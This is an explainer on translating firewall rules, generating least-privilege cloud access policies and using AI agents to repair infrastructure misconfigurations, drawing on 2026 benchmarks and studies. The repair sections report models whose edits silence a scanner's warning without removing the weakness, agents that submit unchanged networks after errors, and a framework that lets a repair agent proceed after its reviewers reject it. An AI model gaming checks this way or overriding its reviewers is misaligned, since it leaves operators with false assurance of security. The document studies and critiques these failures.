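A firewall's default action applies to traffic that no rule matches. An ACL denies this traffic, but another firewall may permit it between two machines in the same zone. If an engineer copies the written rules to a different firewall without accounting for the default, the new configuration can wrongly block or allow connections even though every line looks right.

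One device may be stateful, like the shop's security groups, and the other stateless. A stateless firewall doesn't track connections and checks every packet separately, so it needs another rule for the database's replies to the reporting job, which go from port 5432 to a high-numbered port that the job's machine picked for that connection. A translator that leaves this rule out will break the job. The reply rule is unnecessary when translating from stateless to stateful. If the translator copies it anyway as an inbound permit, an intruder on the database can open new connections to thousands of ports on the job's machine.

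Similar settings can even have different logic. Lin and colleagues describe a feature that steers traffic over links according to the colours engineers assign to those links. When several colours are listed for inclusion, Juniper's routers accept a link that has any one of them, while the corresponding setting on Cisco's requires all of them. Some features have no equivalent. A rule permitting a particular application may become a rule permitting a port, which lets through any program that uses the port. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli want the compiler either to refuse such cases or to choose a cautious approximation and show it to the reviewer.

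### An exception without a deny

An ordered list can express an exception in two lines. Suppose a company lets its whole internal network reach a service, apart from the guest network:

```
deny    10.20.0.0/16
permit  10.0.0.0/8
```

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed. A /8 block holds about 16.8 million addresses and a /16 block holds 65,536. One /8 block therefore contains 256 /16 blocks, and the list permits 255 of them.

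A security group can't contain the deny. To get the same effect, the translator has to describe everything except the guest network using permits alone. It splits the /8 block in half, permits the half without the guest network, splits the other half again, and carries on until only the guest network is left. That takes eight splits and leaves eight permits:

| Permitted block | Number of /16 blocks in it |
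|---|---|
| 10.128.0.0/9 | 128 |
| 10.64.0.0/10 | 64 |
| 10.32.0.0/11 | 32 |
| 10.0.0.0/12 | 16 |
| 10.24.0.0/13 | 8 |
| 10.16.0.0/14 | 4 |
| 10.22.0.0/15 | 2 |
| 10.21.0.0/16 | 1 |

The right-hand column adds up to 255, as it should. No smaller set of blocks would cover the same addresses, and excluding a single address from the /8 block would take 24 blocks.

One advantage of a security group is that all its rules are permits, so they can't contradict each other and their order doesn't matter. But the rules no longer show the reason for the exception. A later engineer, or an agent asked to tidy up, may see eight permits that nearly cover 10.0.0.0/8 and merge them into one, which lets the guests in. The exception is also easier to defeat by accident, because any new permit that includes 10.20.0.0/16 cancels it, whereas the deny at the top of the ordered list holds whatever anyone adds below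 it. A description beside the rules would help, and so would a test that sends a packet from a guest address and checks that it is blocked.

### Comparing reachability before and after a change

A reviewer who reads only the edited lines can miss all of these mistakes. Network verification compares what the old and new configurations would do. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) uses Batfish to work out where traffic from each source to each block of destination addresses would go under each configuration. Its software turns the results into a long list of statements, such as that traffic from a certain router can or can't reach a certain block, always passes through a particular router on the way, or spreads across a given number of paths. It then lists the statements that changed between the two configurations.

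For the shop's original finding, where the hurried engineer had opened the database to every address, the comparison would come out like this:

| Who can connect to the database on port 5432 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting job | Yes, through the open rule | Yes, through its own rule |
| Any other internet address | Yes | No |

The only difference was the one the team wanted. If the agent had deleted the open rule without adding one for the job, the second row would also have changed, and the team would have learned of the mistake before 2 a.m.

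The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In the faulty configurations that Protogeros and colleagues generated, the average fault changed about 50 lines out of 16,100, but the most disruptive one altered almost half the statements about the network. Batfish can also prove properties of an ACL for whole ranges of packets, so it can find a source that nobody thought to test. (Similar proofs exist for access policies.) This method suits translation between vendors particularly well because the old device's behaviour is the specification. The two versions should treat every packet alike, apart from any differences the team has agreed to accept.

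The method has limits. Protogeros and colleagues note that verification tools cover a limited set of protocols and sometimes model a network's behaviour wrongly. Their own comparison assumes a single network state, but after a link failure traffic may take another path and meet a different firewall. A comparison also shows only what changed, so if the database was wrongly open to the guest network both before and after the edit, that error won't appear in the list of differences.

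### How models do on whole networks

In April 2026, Protogeros and colleagues published Cornetto, a benchmark that scores language models on repairing broken networks. It contains 231 networks with between 20 and 754 devices and up to eight faults at once. One of the 27 types of fault is a deny rule at the top of an ACL, which blocks everything that the permit rules below it should let through. Each model received the configuration files and a list of what no longer worked, and had to propose a repair in a single pass.

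The best of the nine models, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else, and on average it restored more than half of the lost behaviour. Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired 24.3%. It restored less of the lost behaviour but caused fewer new faults, so an organisation that fears outages might reasonably prefer it. All the models had more difficulty identifying every fault as the number of faults grew, and they often stopped after repairing only some.

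*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) reports much higher scores. It gave agents 480 tasks on small emulated networks, with up to 20 turns to type commands, look at the results and correct mistakes. It tested two sizes of Qwen3 and two of DeepSeek V4, each with and without an extended reasoning mode. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 85.2% of the tasks without that mode but only 73.8% with it, partly because the agent sometimes gave up after an error message and submitted an unchanged network. The smallest model, Qwen3 8B, passed fewer than one task in ten in either mode.

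The scores of 25.5% and 85.2% can't be compared directly as a measure of four months' progress, because Cornetto's networks are larger and have several faults, and its models got one attempt. The chance to check and correct mistakes probably also accounts for some of the difference. In one successful run, the agent gave a router a new setting, and the router accepted it without reporting an error but dropped an earlier setting on the same connection. A model that only wrote commands would have left the network broken, but the agent noticed that a route was wrong, read the configuration back, restored the lost setting and moved the new one to another router.

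Other failures would worry a firewall administrator more. In one run, the agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own numbering scheme, which was consistent but useless for that network. The tests can also miss side effects, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because they check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. A change that did its job but also opened a path nobody had mentioned could score full marks. The 85.2% probably overstates performance on firewall work, because the tasks cover routing and related protocols rather than firewalls, where an extra open path is the main danger.

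In *NetInspector* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and Gu study access requests that conflict with existing policy. For example, a lab manager might request access to a service for one machine when a standing rule blocks the student dormitories from that service. The two conflict if the machine is in a dormitory, but a model that sees only the text of the rule and the request can't tell where the machine is. On a set of 2,224 synthetic examples, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and a specially trained GPT-4.1 missed between 32% and 58% of the conflicts, depending on the model and the prompt. (The abstract gives 35–48%, a range that the text later assigns to older systems without language models.) A random forest, a much simpler kind of machine learning, missed only 6%, but it had learned from labelled examples, and the system built on it did far worse when the researchers changed the mix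 of services in the requests.

Zhang and colleagues then gave models tools to look up group membership, network paths and link capacity, and required a lookup before any verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 172 conflicts with a simple prompt and 19 with the full system, which also raised fewer false alarms. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, false alarms fell from 573 to 83, but missed conflicts rose from 72 to 116. Lookups help, but a team would have to measure the effect on the model it plans to use. Zhang and colleagues expect more misses on real networks than on their synthetic ones.

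### What no check can settle

Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, published in September, ask which network tasks allow a cheap automatic check at all. They define the check by a one-way implication. If P(x, y) means that answer y is correct for request x, and Q is the check, then

P(x, y) ⟹ Q(x, y, s)

where s is whatever the check knows about the network. Every correct answer passes, so a failed check proves the answer wrong. A passed check proves much less, because some wrong answers pass too.

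The number of wrong answers that pass depends on the task. Masood and Nofal check structured rules generated from requests by confirming that every place and address in the answer also appears in the request, and that the number of rules roughly matches the number of requirements. These tests catch invented addresses and forgotten clauses, but 5.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong. In the shop, this kind of check would pass a rule that let the database connect to the reporting job instead of the other way round, because both names appear in the request and there is one rule for one requirement.

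They found no false accepts when a single request contradicted itself. If one sentence says that Geneva can reach an address block and another says that it can't, a short program will find the clash every time. The high miss rates in Zhang and colleagues' study were for conflicts that depended on facts outside the text, such as who lives in a dormitory. If the program finds no clash, the request may still contain conflicts.

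On some tasks, an automatic check can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Masood and Nofal's example is a multiple-choice test of telecommunications knowledge, where a wrong option is just as well formed as the right one. Seven small models with a larger one as backup scored 78.2% on it, hardly better than the best small model alone. Firewall work includes similar questions. If someone has written down that the shop wants the reporting job to reach the database and the guests not to, a program can confirm that both are true. But it can't determine from the request or the network's settings whether the job should read the live database at all, or whether a nightly copy would do.

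## Writing access policies

A firewall rule can let the reporting job reach the shop's database, but the job's access policy determines whether it may fetch the database password and where it may save the sales summary. A language model can usually write such a policy with valid syntax, and its statements can go in any order, unlike the rules in many firewalls. Working out which permissions a program needs is harder. If the policy leaves one out, the program fails, perhaps months later, but extra permissions can go unnoticed.

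### How AWS decides a request

Each request to AWS comes from a principal (a person or program) and names an action, such as writing a file, and a resource, such as a folder. AWS (2025) describes how its software decides whether to accept the request:

1. By default, the answer is no. The only exception is the account's root user, who has full access.
2. The software searches all the policies that apply for a statement that denies the request. One such statement settles the matter, whatever other policies allow.
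3. If it finds none, it looks for a statement that allows the request. Without one, the default stands.

The order in which AWS reads the policies makes no difference, as AWS's *Evaluation logic* confirms. A policy for the reporting job needs only two statements:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:111122223333:secret:reporting-db-a1b2c3" },
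    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/daily/*" }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the job fetch its database password, and the second lets it write files to one folder in S3, AWS's file storage service. The asterisk stands for any text. The policy has no principal because an engineer attaches it to the job's role, the identity the job runs under. It has no statement for the orders because the job reads them through port 5432 with the password.

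If the job tries to delete a file, AWS refuses because neither statement allows it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls this an implicit deny. It lasts only until someone adds a statement that allows deletion. An explicit deny, a statement with the effect "Deny", would still block deletion after that. Explicit denies are therefore a good way to prevent actions that must never happen, since an agent that later drafts an overly broad permission can't override them by accident.

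Several policies can apply to the same request. An organisation can set limits for all its accounts, a permissions boundary can cap what a role may do, and a resource can have its own policy. An allow in the job's policy may therefore have no effect. AWS explains that in some cases a resource's policy can grant access that the principal's policy doesn't mention. An agent that reads only one of these policies can overestimate or underestimate the access allowed.

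### Excess and missing permissions

Let G be the set of permissions that a policy grants and N the set that the program needs. Excess permission is the share of granted permissions that the program doesn't need. Missing permission is the share of needed permissions that the policy doesn't grant:

excess = |G \ N| / |G|

missing = |N \ G| / |N|

Suppose a developer gives the reporting job every S3 action by writing `s3:*` but forgets to let it read the password. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, count 106 actions under that wildcard. The job needs only one of them, so the excess is 105/106, or 99%. It needs two permissions in total and lacks the one for the password, so the missing share is 1/2, or 50%. The developer will learn about the missing permission when the job fails, but may never notice the 105 unneeded ones.

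These shares give every permission the same weight, although deleting a file does more harm than listing it. They also depend on N, which a team can only estimate. Each of the usual sources for that estimate has its own errors:

| Source | Evidence of need | How the policy becomes too broad | How it becomes too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | What the program did in a chosen period | The log includes mistaken or refused attempts | A rare task fell outside the period |
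| Program code | Calls to cloud services in the source files | The target is unknown until the program runs | A call goes through a library that the analysis can't follow |
| Written request | A person's description | The wording is loose | The person forgot something |

### Policies from activity logs

IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that AWS offers its customers, drafts a policy from a role's past activity. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the procedure:

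1. An engineer picks a role and a period of up to 90 days.
2. The tool reads the account's activity log, CloudTrail, and finds the services and actions that the role used.
3. It writes a template. For some services the template lists the actions, and for others the engineer has to add them.
4. The engineer replaces placeholders with the names of actual resources.
5. The engineer attaches the finished policy and removes the old, broad one. If the old one stays, the role loses nothing, because AWS still honours every allow in it.

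An agent could do the engineer's part, but it would need to know what the log leaves out. The tool doesn't identify data events, such as reads and writes of files in S3. The shop's job writes a file every night, so somebody would have to add `s3:PutObject` to the template. The tool also omits `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail doesn't track it. It reviews refused requests as well as successful ones, so a template may include an action that the role attempted but never had permission for. The documentation gives no figures for how often the resulting policies are too broad or too narrow.

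The time limit can break a program. Suppose the reporting job's role is also used by a year-end task that makes a snapshot, a full copy of the database, for the accountants on 1 January. On 1 October an engineer generates a policy from the previous 90 days, back to 3 July, and adds the file permission by hand.

| Permission | When the role needs it | In the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the password | Every night | Yes |
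| Write the summary | Every night | Yes |
| Create a snapshot | 1 January | No |
| Check whether the snapshot is finished | 1 January | No |

The new policy grants no excess permissions, but it lacks two of the four needed, so its missing share is 50%. The summary arrives every morning for three months. Then the snapshot fails on a public holiday, and the engineer on call has little reason to suspect a change made in October.

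Repeating the exercise every quarter wouldn't quite solve this, since four periods of 90 days cover only 360 days. AWS, however, recommends the shortest possible period because the tool then finishes sooner, and its tutorial *Generating a policy based on access activity* uses the last seven days, which could miss a monthly job. AWS does tell users to review and customise the result, but a reviewer who looks only at the template can't see a task that isn't in it. An agent should at least search the organisation's schedules and code for rare jobs before it proposes removing anything.

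### Policies from program code

The year-end task's code contains the snapshot call all year round. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's tool, PrivLess, published in July 2026, reads such calls without running the program. It works on applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions when an event triggers them:

1. The tool's makers compile a list that pairs each call to AWS with the permission it needs. Reading a file needs one permission, for example, and reading an old version of the file needs another.
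2. For each function, the tool finds all the calls that the code can reach, including those in shared modules.
3. It traces variables to find out which folder or table each call uses.
4. It compares the result with the developer's existing policy. It drops anything that the developer never granted, and keeps some permissions that the code doesn't visibly use but that fit the function's other activity.
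5. It writes a separate policy for each function.

A task-list service in the study shows why the last step helps. Its five functions shared a policy with six permissions, but each function needed only one, so 25 of the 30 grants (83.3%) were unnecessary.

Across 789 open-source applications, Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted 538,390 granted permissions and 1,896 needed ones, an excess of 99.65%. The total says more about wildcards than about ordinary policies. By their averages, the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions account for about 98% of all the grants. The other 605 could lose about 62% of theirs. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. (The paper is inconsistent about the means, giving 418.75 granted and 1.55 needed in the introduction but 683.37 and 2.40 in the evaluation.)

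All these figures use PrivLess's own estimate as N. If the tool misses a call, it counts a needed permission as excess. It can miss calls made through third-party libraries or through direct web requests that bypass AWS's libraries. The fourth step also assumes that the developer's policy works, so the tool can tighten that policy but can't add permissions it lacks.

To test whether the tighter policies break anything, the researchers ran five applications under the old and new policies on AWS and on LocalStack, software that imitates AWS. One application never deployed. Of the 31 functions in the other four, they report "preserved" behaviour for 29 on LocalStack and 21 on AWS, where deployment problems blocked another nine. But they also count a function as preserved if it failed in the same way under both policies. Their detailed results show that the number of working functions fell from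 24 to 23 on LocalStack and from 16 to 15 on AWS under the new policies. They attribute one of the two new failures to a missed call in third-party middleware and the other to randomness in the application.

That is encouraging, though the sample is tiny. The researchers assume that one call to each function runs all its code, but a branch that handles a rare error could need a permission the test never used.

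*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, March 2026) extends the approach to Google Cloud and Azure and adds a language model. Ordinary code analysis, rather than the model, determines the permissions. It finds each cloud call, traces the resources the call uses, maps the call to a permission and writes the policy in the provider's format. The language model, a version of DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter coding model that the researchers trained further for the task, then inserts checks into the function's code. While the function runs, these checks block any cloud call that the analysis didn't list.

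Shin and colleagues report 94.8% coverage of 8,322 functions, meaning that the tool extracted permissions down to individual resources for that percentage of them. The figure doesn't measure whether those permissions match what the functions need. It also seems to be miscalculated, since the paper's breakdown adds up to 7,991 successes, or 96.0%, rather than the stated 7,891. Most failures involved resources that the program chooses only while running, or actions that need a wildcard. For those functions the tool could produce only broader permissions, so a failed extraction usually leads to more access than the function needs.

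The evidence for the inserted checks is thinner. After the extra training, the model's score rose from 24.2 to 77.5 on BLEU, a measure of how closely generated text resembles a reference answer, but code can resemble the reference and still let a forbidden call through. In a demonstration, the system stopped one function from misusing another. The checks added only 3.9 to 7.2 milliseconds on average, depending on the provider. However, they enforce the list even when the cloud policy allows more, so if the analysis has missed a call, adding the permission to the policy won't fix the function.

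### Policies from a written request

An agent that sets up a new program has no log to read and perhaps no code. It may have only a sentence from a developer. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write AWS policies from three kinds of request:

| Form of request | Example | Policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of individual requests | Alice may change the permissions on one named file | 100 | The policies decided 83.82% of the listed requests correctly, on average |
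| Loose description | Alice may read objects in the public bucket | 47 | Most policies differed from the original in both directions |
| Structured line | `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/` | 47 | Most policies were more precise |

A software engineer described 47 existing policies in two ways, 40 of them from AWS user forums. GPT-4 wrote policies from these descriptions, and the researchers compared them with the originals. When the description was loose, GPT-4 tended to write policies that were too broad.

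The 83.82% score is less impressive than it looks because each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow but only five to 20 to deny. On a list with 90 to allow and 12 to deny, a policy that allowed everything would score 88%. A useful test would report the two kinds of mistake separately, because wrongly allowing a request creates a security hole, while wrongly denying one breaks a program.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tried to remove the ambiguity. They had models explain 587 policies in words and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt 86.4% to 93.7% of the policies with exactly the same effect. A Claude model apparently rebuilt only 36%, though its explanations were consistent. Models without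 reasoning rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8%.

In the same study, reasoning models predicted whether a policy would allow or deny each of 20 requests, half of which it allowed. They were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were from 2025, with Grok 3 scoring highest, and newer ones may do better. But an agent doesn't need to predict the answer, because ordinary software can compute it exactly.

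The errors can be small. In one of the researchers' examples, a request to let developers read project files leads to a policy that covers `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. The policy looks reasonable, but it also covers `project-salaries` if that folder exists.

Vatsa and colleagues conclude that using a language model to write access policies is paradoxical. If a request is complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can turn it into a policy. If it is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's policy against. This conclusion is too pessimistic about drafting, since a person who can't write a full specification may still recognise a wrong policy when shown its effects. But it is a good reason not to let the same agent interpret a vague request, write the policy and approve it.

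### Searching for newly allowed requests

When a policy already exists, software can compare it with the proposed replacement over every possible request. Suppose an agent tidies the reporting job's policy and shortens the folder name from `daily/*` to `d*`. The job still works, and a test with last night's summary passes. To find out what else has changed, the software writes each version as a logical formula about a request:

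old = (action is PutObject) ∧ (resource matches shop-reports/daily/\*)

new = (action is PutObject) ∧ (resource matches shop-reports/d\*)

It then passes the formula new ∧ ¬old to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here the solver might return a request to write `shop-reports/drafts/prices.csv`, which the new policy allows and the old one denies. The edit has therefore widened the job's access.

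A full policy has more statements but the same structure. If A₁, A₂ and so on describe the requests that each allow statement matches, and D₁, D₂ and so on do the same for the deny statements, the policy's formula is

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Narrowing a deny statement can grant access, which is easy to overlook when reading an edit. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician's policy allows everyone to read every file but also denies everyone access to every file, so nobody can read anything. The musician then exempts some songs and lyrics from the deny statement. Because the policy already allows everyone to read every file, this edit makes those songs and lyrics public without adding an allow statement.

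AWS has a proprietary tool, Zelkova, that translates policies into such formulas. A later version also checks whether a policy blocks public access. Vatsa and colleagues use a similar encoding in an open tool and search in both directions. They applied it to 546 pairs, each consisting of an original policy and an altered copy:

| Does the new policy allow anything the old one denied? | Does it deny anything the old one allowed? | Meaning | Pairs |
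|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same effect | 126 |
| Yes | No | More permissive | 302 |
| No | Yes | Stricter | 48 |
| Yes | Yes | Access gained and lost | 44 |

The remaining 26 pairs ran out of time, and an agent should treat that result as a failed check rather than a pass.

If the solver proves that new ∧ ¬old has no solution, no request is allowed by the new policy but not by the old one, so the change grants no new access. This is formal verification, but it covers only the policies included in the formulas. If they leave out the resource's own policy or an organisation-wide limit, the result may not hold for the real account.

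A single request can also trigger others. Shin and colleagues describe a function that isn't allowed to access a second database but is allowed to call another function that can. Each policy looks correct on its own, but together they let the first function reach the data. Comparing the first function's old and new policies wouldn't reveal this if both allowed the call.

The proof doesn't establish that the policy is what its owner wants. If the old policy gave the reporting job all 106 S3 actions and the new one gives it 105, the check passes. The policy that breaks the year-end task also passes, because it only removes permissions. Searching for requests that the old policy allows and the new one doesn't (old ∧ ¬new) would find the lost snapshot request, but if the old policy was full of wildcards, that request could be one among thousands. Owners can add some of their intentions as formulas,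 for instance that nobody outside the company may read the reports or that the role must be able to create a snapshot, but someone has to think of those conditions first.

### Putting the difference into words

A solver's single example may not tell a reviewer how far a change reaches, and an exact description can be unreadable. For the musician's policy it ran to more than 4,000 characters. Vatsa and colleagues' tool, PolicySummarizer, has a language model shorten it, with this result:

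```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
```

The tool then compares the two descriptions by dividing the number of resource names that match both by the number that match either. A score of 1 means that the descriptions agree on every name up to a set length, which was 100 characters for AWS. If the score is below the user's threshold, the tool shows the exact description instead. Claude Sonnet 4's best of five attempts scored 1 on 497 of 546 AWS policies but zero or close to it on 27, so the comparison is essential. The researchers recommend a threshold of 1 for important reviews.

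They tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers. One task used a policy with a broad wildcard hidden among narrow statements. Only 25 people listed everything the policy allowed after reading the raw text, but all 41 did with the summary. In another task, two policies looked different but had the same effect. Only 16 people saw from the raw text that no access had been removed, compared with 38 using the tool. Everyone read the raw text first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers cautiously estimate that it could account for half or slightly more, but not all. The comparison task also didn't test whether people could find a real change between two policies.

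### Microsoft's Conditional Access agent

Microsoft's Conditional Access policies control how people sign in, for example by requiring multifactor authentication or blocking an outdated sign-in method. The Conditional Access optimisation agent in Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, looks for gaps in these policies. According to Microsoft, the agent scans once a day for users, applications and agent identities that have appeared in the last 24 hours and determines whether existing policies should cover them. It also suggests merging similar policies. An administrator can apply a suggestion through what Microsoft calls "one-click remediation", and the agent does not change existing policies without that approval.

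New policies can start in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done at each sign-in without enforcing it, much like the counting mode of the shop's web application firewall. In February 2026, Microsoft documented a default that let the agent create report-only policies by itself. By June, Microsoft had reversed that default, so the agent can't create even a report-only policy unless an administrator allows it. An organisation that set up the agent in winter should check its setting.

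For a report-only policy, the agent can also propose a five-phase rollout, which Microsoft says begins with small, low-risk groups. An administrator reviews the groups and starts the rollout.

A Conditional Access policy adds restrictions, so errors in it have the opposite effect from those in the reporting job's policy. It leaves accounts exposed if it covers too little and locks people out if it covers too much. The agent reviews at most 300 users and 150 applications in a run, so a company that adds 1,000 accounts in a day should check that the agent didn't miss any. Report-only mode can reveal lockouts only for people who sign in during the trial. An outside auditor who signs in once a year won't appear in the results, just as the shop's year-end task didn't appear in the 90-day log.

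## Repairing misconfigurations

A repair can look sensible and leave the weakness exactly where it was. Chauhan gives an example from IaC-Guard-V, a framework for testing AI-written repairs. A Terraform file describes a template for new virtual machines, and the scanner Checkov reports that their disks lack encryption. The correct repair is to add a line that turns on encryption for the disk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changes a different line instead, one that gives each machine a public address:

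```
- associate_public_ip_address = true
+ associate_public_ip_address = false
```

A busy reviewer could easily approve this, because removing a machine's public address often makes it safer. But the disks stay unencrypted, and if the template belonged to the shop's web servers, customers might be unable to reach them. Chauhan's software scanned the edited file, got the same finding and returned it to the model, which wrote the correct repair on its second attempt.

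### From a finding to a tested fix

For the shop's open database port, a repair loop of this kind would start with a finding that lists the broken rule, the security group and the line numbers in the Terraform file. The agent can locate the bad line from this, but the finding doesn't include the reporting job, so the agent has to collect the rest of the file, other files that refer to the same group and the database's connection logs before it drafts a fix. It then edits the file and runs the tests. If one fails, the agent tries again with the test's output added to its instructions. The loop stops when every test passes or the agent runs out of attempts, and a person should then take over whatever remains.

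Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, measured how much context helps AI models repair misconfigurations in Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs, called containers, across a group of machines. They gave six models 10,000 Kubernetes configuration files containing 13,495 distinct misconfigurations. GPT-5.4 corrected 44.38% of them when given only the faulty file, and 89.90% when the request also named the type of misconfiguration. Adding a description of the problem raised this only to 90.62%.

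Chauhan found the opposite for Terraform. A request that named the broken rule and the affected resource did worse than a general request to fix the file's security. Chauhan suggests two reasons. The detailed request made the model return the whole file inside a structured data format, which makes formatting errors more likely. It also focused the model on one resource when others in the file had the same fault. The second reason may reflect the test as much as the models, since a repair passed only if the rule no longer failed anywhere in the file.

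IaC-Guard-V applies three checks to each repair. The scanner must still be able to read the file, the original finding must be gone, and no new rule may fail. If F(A) is the set of rules that the original file breaks, F(A′) the set that the repaired file breaks, and v the rule to be fixed, the last two checks are

v ∉ F(A′)

F(A′) \ F(A) = ∅

The framework also counts the changed lines, but a long edit doesn't fail for its length. Chauhan tried three ways of requesting repairs to 50 Terraform files, each with a different broken rule. The percentages are repairs that passed all three checks:

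| Model | General request | Request naming the rule and resource | Loop with up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The scanner could read every one of these repairs, so valid syntax is weak evidence that a repair works. Similarly, in an older study of containers, *LLMSecConfig* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had a parsing score of 99.8% but a pass rate of only 40.2%.

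With Opus, the loop cost about five cents and took an average of 15 seconds per file. Seventeen of Opus's 46 successes came on the first attempt, 28 on the second and one on the third, so allowing many retries would probably add little. Feedback can also make repairs worse. Sonnet repaired three files in response to the general request but failed on them in the loop, apparently because it overcorrected after a failed first attempt.

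Repair rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of weakness. Across the three models, the loop repaired 97% of missing-encryption cases, which often need only one added line. It repaired 71% of excessive-access cases and 67% of network-hardening cases. These two kinds are closer to the firewall rules and access policies that can expose the shop's database.

### What the studies count as success

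Chauhan used Checkov both to guide the model and to score it, so the loop's results measure how often a model can edit a file until it passes Checkov's checks. The files were small ones from Checkov's own test suite, each written to trigger particular rules. Chauhan didn't deploy any of the repairs.

The check for new faults can also miss some, because it compares the names of broken rules rather than where they are broken. Suppose the shop's file already leaves one database open to the internet. If an agent opens a second database while repairing a different fault, the same rule fails before and after, so the comparison finds nothing new.

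Ghorab and colleagues used a somewhat stricter test. A corrected file had to fit the official Kubernetes schema, and three scanners had to find nothing wrong with it. To help the models pass, the researchers built Kubecurity, a program that runs before and after the model's edit and doesn't use a language model itself. It fills in missing required fields with default values, converts values of the wrong type and removes invalid sections. With Kubecurity, GPT-5.4's score rose from 90.62% to 98.60%, and even the weakest model reached 93.98%.

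Some of that improvement could weaken security. If a model misplaces a setting that restricts access, removing the invalid section makes the file valid but also removes the restriction. The scanners would detect this only if one of them had a rule for it. GPT-5.4 with Kubecurity still introduced 79 new misconfigurations that the scanners did detect. The researchers say that fuller descriptions reduced new misconfigurations, but their counts for the fullest description and for no description are identical in five of the six models and differ by one in the sixth. That looks like a copying error, so the claim needs checking.

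*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) applied a repair loop to running machines instead of files. The researchers set up virtual machines with Rocky Linux 9, a version of Linux, and scanned them against a US defence agency's security checklist. A fixed filter first set aside findings about disk partitions, where a mistake could stop a machine from starting, and an agent sorted the rest. Another agent proposed each repair, and two more reviewed it, one for quality and one for possible harm to the system. After approval, the agent that proposed the repair ran the commands on the machine, and the scanner repeated the check for that one finding. The researchers counted a repair as successful if this check passed.

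The best model, gpt-oss-120b, repaired 110 of 150 findings (73%) on the largest machine, 32 of 60 on the medium one, and only 4 of 13 on the smallest. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the larger machines had more of the easy, mechanical findings, such as file permissions. They write that the largest machine started with about 250 findings but don't explain why the results cover 150. Out of 250, the 110 repairs would be 44%.

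As in Chauhan's test, most of the benefit came early. On the largest machine, the first pass fixed 98 findings, the second 9 and the third 3.

More worryingly, SHIELDS's published instructions let the repairing agent go ahead with its best plan if the reviewing agent rejects three in a row, so the review can't stop a mistake that the repairing agent keeps making. The reviewers also have no information about what software the machine is supposed to run, a problem Hamara and colleagues leave to future work. A repair could therefore pass the scan and leave the operating system healthy, but stop the application the machine was meant to run.

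| Study | What the agent repaired | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Chauhan | Terraform and Kubernetes files | Checkov can read the file, the finding has gone and no new rule fails |
| Ghorab and colleagues | Kubernetes files | The file fits the schema and three scanners find nothing |
| Hamara and colleagues | Running Linux machines | A repeat scan for the one finding passes |

None of these definitions includes a working application. The scores can't be ranked against each other either, because the tasks and the tests differ.

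### Why a silent scanner proves little

An edit can remove the pattern that a scanner looks for without removing the weakness. Suppose Checkov objects to the shop's database accepting connections from 0.0.0.0/0, and an agent replaces that rule with two:

```
0.0.0.0/1      0.0.0.0   to 127.255.255.255
128.0.0.0/1    128.0.0.0 to 255.255.255.255
```

Together, these blocks cover every address in 0.0.0.0/0. A scanner that looks only for 0.0.0.0/0 would find nothing, although anyone on the internet could still try passwords against the database. Comparing who can reach the database before and after the edit would immediately show that the edit had blocked no one.

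*TerraProbe* looked for repairs like this by giving three older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt to fix each finding. Gemini's edits cleared the targeted finding in 83.3% of cases, but only 39.6% of the repaired files produced a valid plan (Terraform's list of the changes it would make), and only 10.4% were free of all findings. The two lower figures make the repairs look worse than they were. The request told the model to leave unrelated problems alone, so a good repair could leave other findings in place, and many of the real-world files couldn't produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair.

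For each model, human reviewers read 14 repairs of real-world files and judged that eight to ten had stopped the scanner's warning without removing the weakness. In one case, the model split a statement in an access policy into two, one naming specific resources and the other keeping the wildcard that had caused the finding.

This shows that such repairs can pass automated tests, but not how common they are. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involved the same rule. When the researchers added supporting files so that more repairs could produce a plan, they found no such case among 31. The researchers also didn't explain to the models what the rule was meant to prevent, and a fuller request might have helped.

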